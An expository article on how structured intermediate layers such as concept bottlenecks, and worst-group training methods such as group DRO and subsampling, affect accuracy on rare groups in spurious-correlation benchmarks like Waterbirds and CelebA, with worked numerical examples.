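# When structured intermediate representations reduce worst-group failures

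## Groups, averages and structured intermediate layers

In machine learning, a structured intermediate representation, or structured layer, is a stage between a model's input and its answer. Its units have meanings fixed in advance, and every prediction must pass through it. For example, a model that grades knee X-rays might first estimate a short list of findings that radiologists have names for, such as bone spurs, and then work out the grade from that list alone. Researchers built such layers mainly so that people could inspect and correct what a model does. The layers may also be relevant to a different problem, which is that a model can be right nearly all the time and still fail badly on one kind of person or case.

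### Groups and two ways of counting errors

A group is a subset of cases that somebody defines in advance, such as those from speakers of one dialect. If p is a group's share of the data and e is the share of its cases that the model gets wrong, then average error is the sum of p × e over all the groups. Worst-group error is the largest e, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on that group. A rare group has a small p, so its failures have little effect on the average.

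Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image set called Waterbirds that makes the difference easy to see. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted each one onto a scene of land or water, and set a model the task of telling waterbirds (gulls, mallards, pelicans) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. That makes four groups and 4,795 training images, with the group sizes that Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list:

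| Group | Training images | Share of data | Accuracy | Points of average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.5% | 0.36 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% | 1.10 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% | 0.77 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% | 0.47 |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 97.3% | 2.70 |

Sagawa and colleagues measured the 97.3% average accuracy and the 60% worst-group accuracy using average-error training, the ordinary method, which minimizes the average loss over all training cases (papers call it empirical risk minimization, or ERM). The other three accuracies are invented to fit the average, and the table assumes that the worst group is the smallest. On these numbers, the model gets four in ten waterbirds on land wrong, which lowers the average by less than half a point. If it got all of them wrong, the average would still be 96.6%.

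The average also depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land and 642 on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. If every test image counted equally, the model in the table would average 87%. The 97% figure therefore applies to data in which waterbirds rarely appear on land, as in the training set.

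### Spurious cues and core features

The background in these pictures is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in most training cases but does not determine it. The core features, which determine the answer in every group, are those of the bird itself. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

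Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use a small formal model of the same situation. The answer *y* is either −1 or +1. The core feature is *y* plus a little noise. The spurious feature is *a* plus a little noise, multiplied by a scale factor, where *a* equals *y* in 90% of the training cases but in only half of the test cases. The training set alone can't show which feature is core, because that depends on which feature's link to the answer would hold in other data. Benchmark designers supply this outside knowledge by forming one group for each combination of answer and cue. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) include this convention in their formal definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. They add that training to minimize average error will favor the cue when the cue is easier to learn.

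Two more benchmarks from the Waterbirds paper have this structure, and both use material that nobody pasted together.

- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to say whether the person is blond, and the cue is gender: 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men. The smallest group is the 1,387 blond men. Average-error training reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.
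- MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The cue is a negation word (nobody, no, never, nothing) in the second sentence, because 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, against 30% of the pairs without. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence has a negation and does follow. The two accuracies were 82.5% and 65.7%.

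Better tuning can raise these baselines. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, also used average-error training on Waterbirds and CelebA, but chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. A gain over a badly tuned baseline is therefore weak evidence for any method. Better pretraining does not remove the gap between average and worst-group accuracy either. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports 97.8% on average and 72.3% in the worst group of Waterbirds for a classifier on top of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that large language models rely on cues too, namely sentence patterns that tend to occur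 with a subject area.

### What a structured layer is

A structured layer is a function c that turns the input x into a list of values, c(x), each with a meaning that people chose beforehand. A second function g computes the answer, g(c(x)), from this list alone, so it cannot use any information about x that c leaves out.

The best-studied case is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-named concepts and then the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) converts an ordinary neural network into one by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and penalizing units that disagree with human labels for their concepts. The two stages can be trained independently, one after the other, or jointly, with a weight that sets how much the concept labels count relative to the final answer. The paper used 10 clinical concepts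 to predict an arthritis grade from knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing color, to identify 200 species from bird photographs. Averaged over all cases, the jointly trained X-ray model did slightly better than an ordinary network (an error of 0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale), while the bird model did slightly worse, misidentifying the species in 19.9% of photographs against 17.5%. Human concept labels are expensive, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a cheaper variant in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP scores each image for them.

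Speech recognition has an older kind of structured layer made of phonemes, the distinct sounds a language uses to tell words apart. In one of the systems compared in *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), x is a recording, c(x) is a sequence of phonemes, and g is a language model that turns the phonemes into written words. The other system connects the recording to the language model through a learned projector, a layer of numbers with no assigned meanings. A phoneme sequence drops the speaker's pitch and the room's echo. It also drops the difference between "their" and "there", which g has to recover from context.

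Written criteria work the same way when one model grades another's answers. Here x is a question together with an answer, and c(x) is a list of marks. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge model marks each criterion separately as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks by weight. The judge in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) can give partial credit on each criterion, and the raw score is the sum. Both systems use the score as a reward for training the model that wrote the answer. Unlike in the X-ray case, g is a hand-written formula, and only the score passes through the criteria. The model that writes the answers has no structured layer inside it.

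### What it is not

Compression limits how much information passes through a layer but does not fix what its units mean. This matters for rare groups because a layer that could pass only a single yes or no might pass "water in the background", and the model would still be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images. Fixing what the units mean does not limit the amount of information either. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats predicting the concept from the unit and predicting the unit from the concept as separate requirements. Ordinary concept bottleneck training requires only the first, so a unit named "webbed feet" can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage.

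Regularization is any method that limits how closely a model can fit its training data, such as penalizing large weights or stopping training early. It restricts which functions the model can learn without specifying what the hidden units represent.

An explanation produced after the prediction does not constrain the prediction. Some methods search a trained network for directions that match human concepts, but they can find none. When Koh and colleagues tried to read bird attributes off an ordinary network, they got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Editing a layer is a good way to test whether it constrains the prediction. If a radiologist tells a concept bottleneck model that a supposed bone spur is an artifact, the grade can change because it depends on that value. Editing an after-the-fact explanation changes only the explanation. By the same test,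 a network that predicts concepts alongside its answer, or feeds g both the concepts and the raw image, has no structured layer in the sense used here.

### Three possible results

A structured layer that changes the gap between groups can lower worst-group error without raising any other group's error, or it can lower worst-group error while raising error in other groups. The second result is easy to miss or exaggerate because the groups differ so much in size. Raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90% would correct about 17 of that group's 56 training images, and misclassifying 17 more landbirds on land, half a percent of that group, would cancel the improvement in the average.

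The remaining possibility is leveling down, in which the gap narrows because the better-served group gets worse while the other group gains nothing. If accuracy fell from 99.5% to 90% for landbirds on land and stayed at 60% for waterbirds on land, the gap would shrink from 39.5 to 30 points, which would look like progress. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object only to losses that bring no improvement for the disadvantaged group. In cancer detection, such a loss means more missed cancers among patients the system used to serve well. The gap between groups is therefore a poor measure to report without each group's error.

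### When the layer should help for free

No single work named above states the argument that follows; it is a synthesis of their parts. Suppose a layer records a bird's feet, bill and outline, and nothing about the scenery. The thousands of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water now teach g how feet and bills go with the answer, and the 56 waterbirds on land need exactly that rule. They no longer depend on there being only 56 of them. For this to work without a cost to anyone, five conditions have to hold:

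1. **Reducible error.** The worst group's errors must be ones that some model could avoid, since no layer can repair a wrong label or an input that does not contain the answer.
2. **Coverage.** The layer must keep what the task needs in every group, because g cannot recover what c has dropped.
3. **Exclusion.** The layer must keep spurious cues out, or g can rely on them just as an ordinary model does.
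4. **Shared rule.** The same contents must call for the same answer in every group, because a single g that meets conflicting rules has to be wrong for somebody.
5. **Equal encoding.** The model must compute c(x) about equally well for every group, because a correct rule applied to wrong contents gives wrong answers.

Reducible error is a live concern even in the standard benchmark: Hill and colleagues point out that some of the Waterbirds labels are incorrect.

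Coverage and exclusion conflict more than the list suggests. In the toy data of Idrissi and colleagues, a classifier that uses only the core feature errs about once in a hundred billion cases, so removing the cue does no group any noticeable harm. If the noise on the core feature is as large as the signal, the same classifier errs in about 16% of cases in every group. A model with access to the cue would do better wherever the cue points to the right label, so removing it would hurt the large groups. A structured layer can therefore help the worst group without hurting the others only if its contents are sufficient without the cue. Blurry photographs, noisy recordings and vague concepts all make that harder.

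Real layers meet each condition to a degree, and a gain can occur even when one condition fails. A layer with ten named units is also narrow, and the narrowness may act as regularization. To attribute a gain to the units' meanings, an experiment has to compare the structured layer with a layer of the same width whose units are unnamed.

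## Why accurate models fail on rare groups, and what worst-group training changes

The first of the five conditions, reducible error, holds when some model could avoid the worst group's mistakes. One way to check is to train the same network on the same data with a different objective and count how many of those mistakes disappear. The same experiments are relevant to structured layers because these layers constrain the model, and constraints have helped the worst group under some training objectives and hurt it under others.

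### Rare cases that fit in training and fail in testing

A network can fit the 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still often misclassify new ones. Sagawa and colleagues took pretrained networks (ResNet-50 for images, BERT for text) and trained them further on each benchmark until the training loss, which grows as the network gives the right answer less probability, was almost zero. With average-error training, the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, including the rarest, but accuracy on new cases from the worst Waterbirds group was 60%.

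The failure is a gap between training and test accuracy that is much wider for some groups than for others. This limits any remedy that works only through the training loss, because a network that makes no training errors has almost no loss left to reduce in any group.

### The objective: prepare for any mixture of the groups

Average-error training assumes that future cases will come from each group in the same proportions as the training data. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, keeps the groups but allows any proportions, so every set of group shares q₁, …, qₘ that adds up to one gives a possible test distribution.

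For a fixed model with average losses L₁, …, Lₘ on the groups, the loss on a mixture with group weights q₁, …, qₘ is q₁L₁ + … + qₘLₘ. This weighted average never exceeds the largest L, and it equals the largest L when the group with that loss has all the weight. The worst case over all mixtures is therefore a single group's loss, so the training problem is to choose model parameters that make the largest group loss as small as possible.

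Suppose a model's losses on the four Waterbirds groups are 0.1 (landbirds on land), 0.2 (waterbirds on water), 0.6 (landbirds on water) and 1.5 (waterbirds on land). Weighted by the training proportions, the average loss is about 0.16, which looks fine. If the groups are weighted equally, it is 0.6, and for a user who photographs only waterbirds on land, it is 1.5. Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss, which here is 1.5.

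Older versions of robust optimization protect against every distribution within some distance of the training data, which can include distributions that would never occur. Group DRO is less pessimistic, but its guarantee covers only new mixtures of the training groups. It needs a group label for each training example, but not at test time. It also needs comparable losses across groups and some training examples in which the spurious cue and the answer disagree.

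### The algorithm, with one update

Computing every group's loss over the whole data set before each step would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight for each group and alternate between adjusting the weights and adjusting the model. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the weight update in one line: multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, then divide by the total so that the weights add up to one again. With the losses above, equal starting weights and η = 0.5 (large, to make the change visible), one update looks like this:

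| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.250 | 1.051 | 0.187 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.250 | 1.105 | 0.197 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.6 | 0.250 | 1.350 | 0.240 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 0.250 | 2.117 | 0.376 |

The model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss with these weights. Waterbirds on land now have 38% of the influence on that step, compared with 1.2% under average-error training. As the model improves on a heavily weighted group, that group's loss falls and weight shifts to other groups. If the losses stayed constant, waterbirds on land would have about 99% of the weight after ten such updates.

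An earlier algorithm, which switched at each step to whichever group had the highest loss, was unstable. The gradual version adds less than 5% to training time. It converges at a known rate when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum), but neural network losses are not convex. It can still go wrong early in training, when a few noisy examples from a small group can dominate, so *Breaking Spurious Correlations* keeps the group weights equal for the first few passes through the data.

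### What group DRO achieved, and what constraints did without it

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives with standard settings, with a stronger penalty on large weights, and with early stopping. The stronger penalty was 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. With early stopping, the image models made one pass through the training data instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. Each cell below gives average test accuracy, then worst-group test accuracy.

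| Setting | Benchmark | Average-error training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
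| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds, not at all on CelebA and by less than a point on MultiNLI. This is the vanishing-loss problem again, since the average-error and worst-group objectives are both satisfied when every group's training loss is near zero. Early stopping leaves some training loss, so the choice of objective then matters a great deal. Group DRO's average accuracy was lower than that of average-error training stopped at the same point, by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 1.4 on MultiNLI and 2.8 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it was 4.1 points lower than the fully trained ordinary network's, because early stopping itself lowers average accuracy.

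Judging by these numbers, the first condition holds for much of the error. With the same architecture and data, worst-group error fell from 40% to 14% on Waterbirds and from 59% to 12% on CelebA, so at least 65% of it was avoidable on Waterbirds and 80% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it fell only from 34% to 22%. Some of the remaining error is irreducible. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) corrected the labels of three Waterbirds species that the benchmark wrongly counts as waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy under group DRO rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

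When networks were trained to minimize average error on Waterbirds, a strong weight penalty cut worst-group accuracy from 60% to 21.3%, and early stopping cut it to 6.7%, while average accuracy stayed above 93%. Both networks also misclassified most of the worst group's training images. The penalized network got only 35.7% of them right, and the early-stopped one 7.1%.

A constrained network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which errors remain. Under average-error training, getting all 56 waterbirds on land wrong lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 points. Learning the shape of a bird instead of the color of the background may lower it more, by leaving more errors on other images. Under group DRO, those 56 images determine the loss, so the network has to fit them with its limited capacity. The constraint then helps, because a network that can't memorize individual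 images has to find features they share.

Narrowness alone will therefore not protect rare groups. If a layer's ten named units can still encode the background, training on average error may well keep that information. The harm to rare groups isn't inevitable, since the average-error baselines of Idrissi and colleagues avoided it with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy.

### Adjusting for group size

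Even in the penalized group DRO network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's training loss before taking the maximum, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that they choose on validation data. They divide by √n because theoretical bounds on the gap between training and test error tend to shrink at that rate as n grows.

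With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 2/√56 ≈ 0.27 to the training loss for waterbirds on land and 2/√3,498 ≈ 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjusted losses are equal only when the smaller group's raw loss is about 0.23 lower, so training continues to work on that group after the raw losses have become equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The larger groups must have lost accuracy, since the rarest group is too small to move the average by three points. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large, so the small groups did better while the large ones did worse. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy barely changed.

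A simpler alternative to group DRO is to give each group a fixed weight equal to the inverse of its size. After a wider search over settings for all methods, fixed weights came close to group DRO on the image benchmarks, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, below both average-error training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). The rare group there was apparently easy to fit, and fixed weights kept giving it extra weight after its training loss was already very low.

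For convex losses, some set of fixed weights reproduces the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which a compromise setting has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a setting with a worst loss of 1.0.

Worst-group training can still help when the group labels are imperfect. On CelebA, the same researchers replaced gender with a related attribute (wearing lipstick) and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for average-error training with the same penalty.

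### Model size, and why large models memorize rare cases

If weakening the weight penalty hurts the worst group, enlarging the model might too, because it also makes the training data easier to fit. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this while weighting each group in inverse proportion to its size. On CelebA, they widened a small image network by a factor of up to 96. Worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and more than 60% for the widest ones, although average error fell as the network widened. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of image features. Its worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, and no model large enough to fit the training set perfectly did better than 42.4%.

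One study used artificial data to examine why larger models can have higher worst-group error. The data had 3,000 points, each with 100 noisy core measurements centered on the answer (+1 or −1) and 100 spurious measurements centered on a cue. The study varied two settings. The majority share is the fraction of points in which the cue agrees with the answer, 90% by default. The noise ratio is the variance of the core noise divided by the variance of the spurious noise, 100 to 1 by default. A high ratio makes the cue easier to detect than the answer. Small models got worst-group error down to 28.5%, while very large ones leveled off around 55%. Large models did best when the spurious measurements were replaced with pure noise or when the majority share was 50%. Larger size raised worst-group error only when the noise ratio was about one or more.

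One explanation is based on the number of training points a model has to memorize. A large model can always reach zero training error, and it can do so in two ways.

- It can follow the cue and memorize the exceptions. In the default data the cue is nearly noiseless, so the exceptions are the minority points, about 300 of the 3,000.
- It can follow the core measurements and memorize the points where noise makes them misleading. Averaging 100 core measurements leaves noise about as large as the signal, so roughly 16% of the points, or about 480, point the wrong way.

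Following the cue takes less memorizing, and training favors solutions that memorize less. If the majority share were 50%, the cue would have 1,500 exceptions, and the model would rely on the core measurements instead. These counts are rough, but they agree with the effects of varying both settings. A small model can't memorize either set of exceptions. When the groups are weighted equally, following the cue would give it too high a loss on the minority, so it uses the core measurements.

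A linear version of the problem makes the preference for less memorizing precise. Each training point gets many extra random features. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a weight in the direction of one point's random features changes the prediction for that point and almost nothing else. Such a weight memorizes the point, and each memorized point adds to the overall size of the weights. Logistic regression without a penalty ends up at the smallest weights that separate the data with a fixed margin. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority points if the model ignores the core feature, and with the total number of points if it ignores the cue. The resulting theorem covers an extreme case, with less than one minority point in about 2,000 and a very clean cue. In that case, worst-group error is at least two-thirds for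 a large enough model and below a quarter for a model with no random features.

The same analysis explains why weighting stopped working. When a linear model can separate the training data, unpenalized training converges to the same solution whether or not the groups are weighted. Both objectives reached 41.1% on CelebA, which looks like the same effect in a deep network.

### Throwing away most of the data

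Since a model's reliance on a cue depends on how many training examples are exceptions to it, one remedy is to delete majority examples until the cue no longer helps the model. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the remaining CelebA images had 15.1% worst-group error and 11.1% average error, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all the images with weights. On the balanced data, larger models had lower worst-group and average error than smaller ones.

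*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains part of this with extreme value theory. The farthest of 3,500 points drawn from a bell curve will lie about 3.6 standard deviations from the center, while the farthest of 56 will lie about 2.3 away. A classifier that puts its boundary midway between the two sets' outermost points will therefore put it too close to the smaller set. Discarding data from the larger set until the two are the same size removes this bias. The paper proves that discarding data helps for distributions with tails, such as bell curves, but makes no difference for distributions without them, such as uniform ones.

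Subsampling groups requires group labels. Balancing only the classes does not, but it can lower worst-group accuracy. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) cut the larger class to the size of the smaller. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds 3.31 to 1 and the cut shrinks the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. Repeating or upweighting the smaller class instead raised worst-group accuracy at first on CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not. Over long training, the accuracy fell to about its level without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the few examples that training repeats most. Combining mild cutting with mild repetition gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%).

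### Does size still hurt?

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, with and without pretraining, and larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer ResNet cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Size made little difference on CelebA or for any models without pretraining.

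The studies differ mainly in their training objective. Pham and colleagues minimized average error without group labels, whereas in the 2020 experiments larger models did worse on the worst group when training used group weights. The 2020 experiments also included an average-error run, which agrees with Pham's, with worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. A small model trained on average error already relies on the cue, so increasing its size does no further damage. With group weights, the small model starts with low worst-group error, which can then rise with size. The studies also differ in pretraining, which seems to provide features that make the core signal easier to use. In the terms of the simulation, this lowers the ratio between the two kinds of noise, though this reading is an inference that neither paper tests.

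Worst-group accuracy can be low even when increasing model size does not hurt it. Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA, compared with published group DRO figures of 84.6% and 88.3%. They recommend group DRO wherever group labels exist.

LaBonte and colleagues later fine-tuned pretrained networks of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and found that larger models did better on the worst group when the classes were suitably balanced. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fit the training set perfectly and up to 40 among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable kind, larger models were no better or were worse, and the harm was greatest on CivilComments. When they repeated Pham's ResNet experiments with balanced classes, the benefit of size became much stronger on Waterbirds. On CelebA, models of every size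 improved, but size still made little difference.

### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO assumes that each group's training examples represent that group well, which is optimistic for a group with only 56 images, such as waterbirds on land. Jo and colleagues enlarge the set of possible test distributions so that the groups' shares can change and each group's own distribution can also shift by a limited distance. They measure distance in the network's last hidden layer and limit each group's shift to ε/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the group and ε is a tunable constant. The limit for waterbirds on land is therefore nearly eight times the limit for landbirds on land, which have 3,498 images.

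The algorithm adds one step to group DRO. Before each update, it shifts the example's hidden-layer values in the direction that raises the loss, up to the group's limit. It then uses the loss at the shifted values to update both the group weights and the model. The protection is approximate because the algorithm minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss and computes the shift with a single gradient step.

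The experiments changed what the rare group looks like between training and testing. In the modified CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses and all of those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the ordinary benchmark and 59.8% on this one. The extended method reached 72.1%, with average accuracy of 91.3% against 92.4%. On Waterbirds, with only ducks and other waterfowl in the training group and only seabirds in the test group, Group DRO reached 91.7% and the extended method 93.7%. The two methods were within about a point of each other on the unshifted benchmarks, so the standard tests would not have revealed the weakness. A thirty-point drop from a change as ordinary as eyeglasses suggests that published worst-group accuracies are best cases for groups this small.

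### Worst-group training for large pretrained models

For large pretrained models, much of the problem seems to lie in the last layer. An ordinarily trained network often represents both the bird and the background, but its last layer relies too heavily on the background. Retraining only that layer, on held-out data with equally sized groups, recovers much of the lost accuracy with far less computation. Hill and colleagues investigated why and found that retraining gave large gains when the held-out data was better balanced than the training set, but no improvement when it had the same imbalance. Their measurements did not support their initial hypothesis that retraining helps because training examples of one class bunch together in the network's features while held-out examples do not. Two methods that don't use group labels turned out to work mainly by balancing the groups indirectly.

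*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared group DRO, which trains the whole network, with last-layer retraining on small data sets, most with 800 training images. Group DRO generally corrected more, but it took hundreds of passes through the data and led to lower confidence and sometimes lower accuracy for the majority groups.

A model's reliability on the worst group is a separate question from its accuracy. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained last layers on four frozen pretrained networks and had the classifiers return a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With CLIP features and average-error training, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of the worst group. Giving each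 group its own cutoff for admitting a label raised the worst group's figure to 85% without any retraining. Last-layer retraining on balanced groups, with one shared cutoff, also reached 85%. Once each group had its own cutoff, the choice among five training methods changed the worst group's figure by at most 2.4 points. However, group cutoffs require a label or a guess for each image's background at prediction time.

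There is less evidence for language models that generate text. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied the weighting scheme to groups of mathematics problems. In the worst group, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 33.9% to 37.7%, but the weights became concentrated on about 12 groups. Smoothing the noisy loss estimates spread the weights over about 24 groups and raised the share to 39.6%. The total gain is far smaller than the gains on Waterbirds.

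Gains of a few points are also easy to misinterpret. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) studied prompt optimization, which rewrites a language model's instructions and leaves its parameters unchanged, but its statistical point also applies to training. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts improved the worst group by 1.9 points, but picking the best of 36 equally good prompts would yield an average gain of 2.7 points by chance. Worst-group scores can also understate a gain. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points, but worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 because German had become the lowest. Four gains on an initially worst group were statistically significant on Gemma 3 12B, the model for which the optimizers had selected the prompts, but none held on either of two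 other language models.

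## Does the layer keep what each group needs?

A structured layer changes how much a model has to learn. For a group with only 56 training images, that can matter more than how much the group counts during training, which is what worst-group training changes. But g receives only the layer's contents, so no way of training g can recover what c leaves out.

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, states the requirement as conditional independence, meaning that the input should add no information about the answer once the concept values are known. Coverage, the second of the five conditions, requires this within every group. A concept list can nearly meet the requirement on average and still fail badly for one group.

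### Fewer weights to learn, at a price

This example uses invented numbers. Each case has 100 independent Gaussian (bell-curved) inputs with variance 1. The answer is a weighted sum of the inputs without noise, and each group has its own weights. Each group's squared weights add up to 1, so always predicting zero would give an average squared error of 1. The rare group has 20 training examples and the common group has 1,000. Least squares fits each group's weights from that group's examples alone.

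Without a layer, the model has to learn 100 weights per group. The common group has enough examples to determine them exactly, so its error is 0. The rare group's 20 examples determine only 20 of the 100 directions in which the weights could vary. If least squares picks the smallest weights that fit, it recovers on average n/d of the rule's strength, where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. That is a fifth for the rare group, so its error is 1 − n/d = 0.80.

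Now insert a layer with k = 5 units, each a fixed combination of the inputs. The model learns five weights per group. Let ε be the share of a group's rule that no weighting of the five units can reproduce; the literature calls it misspecification. To the model, the lost part looks like noise of size ε. That noise also disturbs the five weights the model does learn, so the error is slightly more than ε:

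error = ε(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

If ε is 0.1, the rare group's error is 0.1 × 19/14 ≈ 0.136 and the common group's is 0.1 × 999/994 ≈ 0.10. Both formulas are special cases of a theorem in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019).

| Setup | Rare group (20 examples) | Common group (1,000 examples) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0.80 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Five units, ε = 0.1 for both groups | 0.136 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
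| Five units, ε = 0 for both groups | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five units, ε = 0.7 for the rare group, 0 for the common group | 0.95 | 0 | 0.019 |

In the second row, the worst group does much better but every other group does worse, so the average error rises about sixfold. With ε = 0, no group does worse. The last row shows a layer that suits only the common group. The rare group does worse than it would with no layer, but the average error barely changes.

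With 20 examples, the rare group gains from the layer as long as its own ε is below about 0.59. When ε = 0.1, a group gains if it has fewer than 90 examples. The common group has no error to reduce here, but real data has noise, and with enough noise in the answers, a slightly incomplete layer can help both groups. When the noise is as strong as the rule itself, the theorem shows that a layer with ε = 0.1 lowers the common group's error from 1.111 to 1.106 and the rare group's from 2.05 to 1.49.

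The illustration also assumes that the layer is available in advance. If the model had to learn c from the same 20 examples, much of the saving would disappear. Real systems get c from a large pretrained network or from human concept labels, so they still rely on pretraining or labeling beyond those 20 examples.

### Choosing the units

A small layer helps only if someone chooses its units well. Belkin and colleagues compare two ways of choosing a subset from 100 inputs, with 40 training examples and a little noise. One method chooses at random, and the other uses knowledge of each input's importance to take the most important first. Importance falls off quickly from one input to the next. By their formulas, a model with all 100 inputs has an error of 0.67. The five most important inputs give 0.17, while five random inputs give 1.14, worse than always predicting zero (1.04).

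Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, define a useful list of concepts by two tests.

- With enough training examples, adding the newest concept must lower the expected error compared with the shorter list. They call this expressiveness.
- With few training examples, a model that uses the list must have a lower expected error than a model that learns from the input directly. They call this model-aware inductive bias.

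Both tests use the expected error over all cases, so a concept that only a rare group needs may look useless. The paper's method for building a concept list has the same weakness, because it asks a language model to propose concepts and keeps those that lower the estimated average error.

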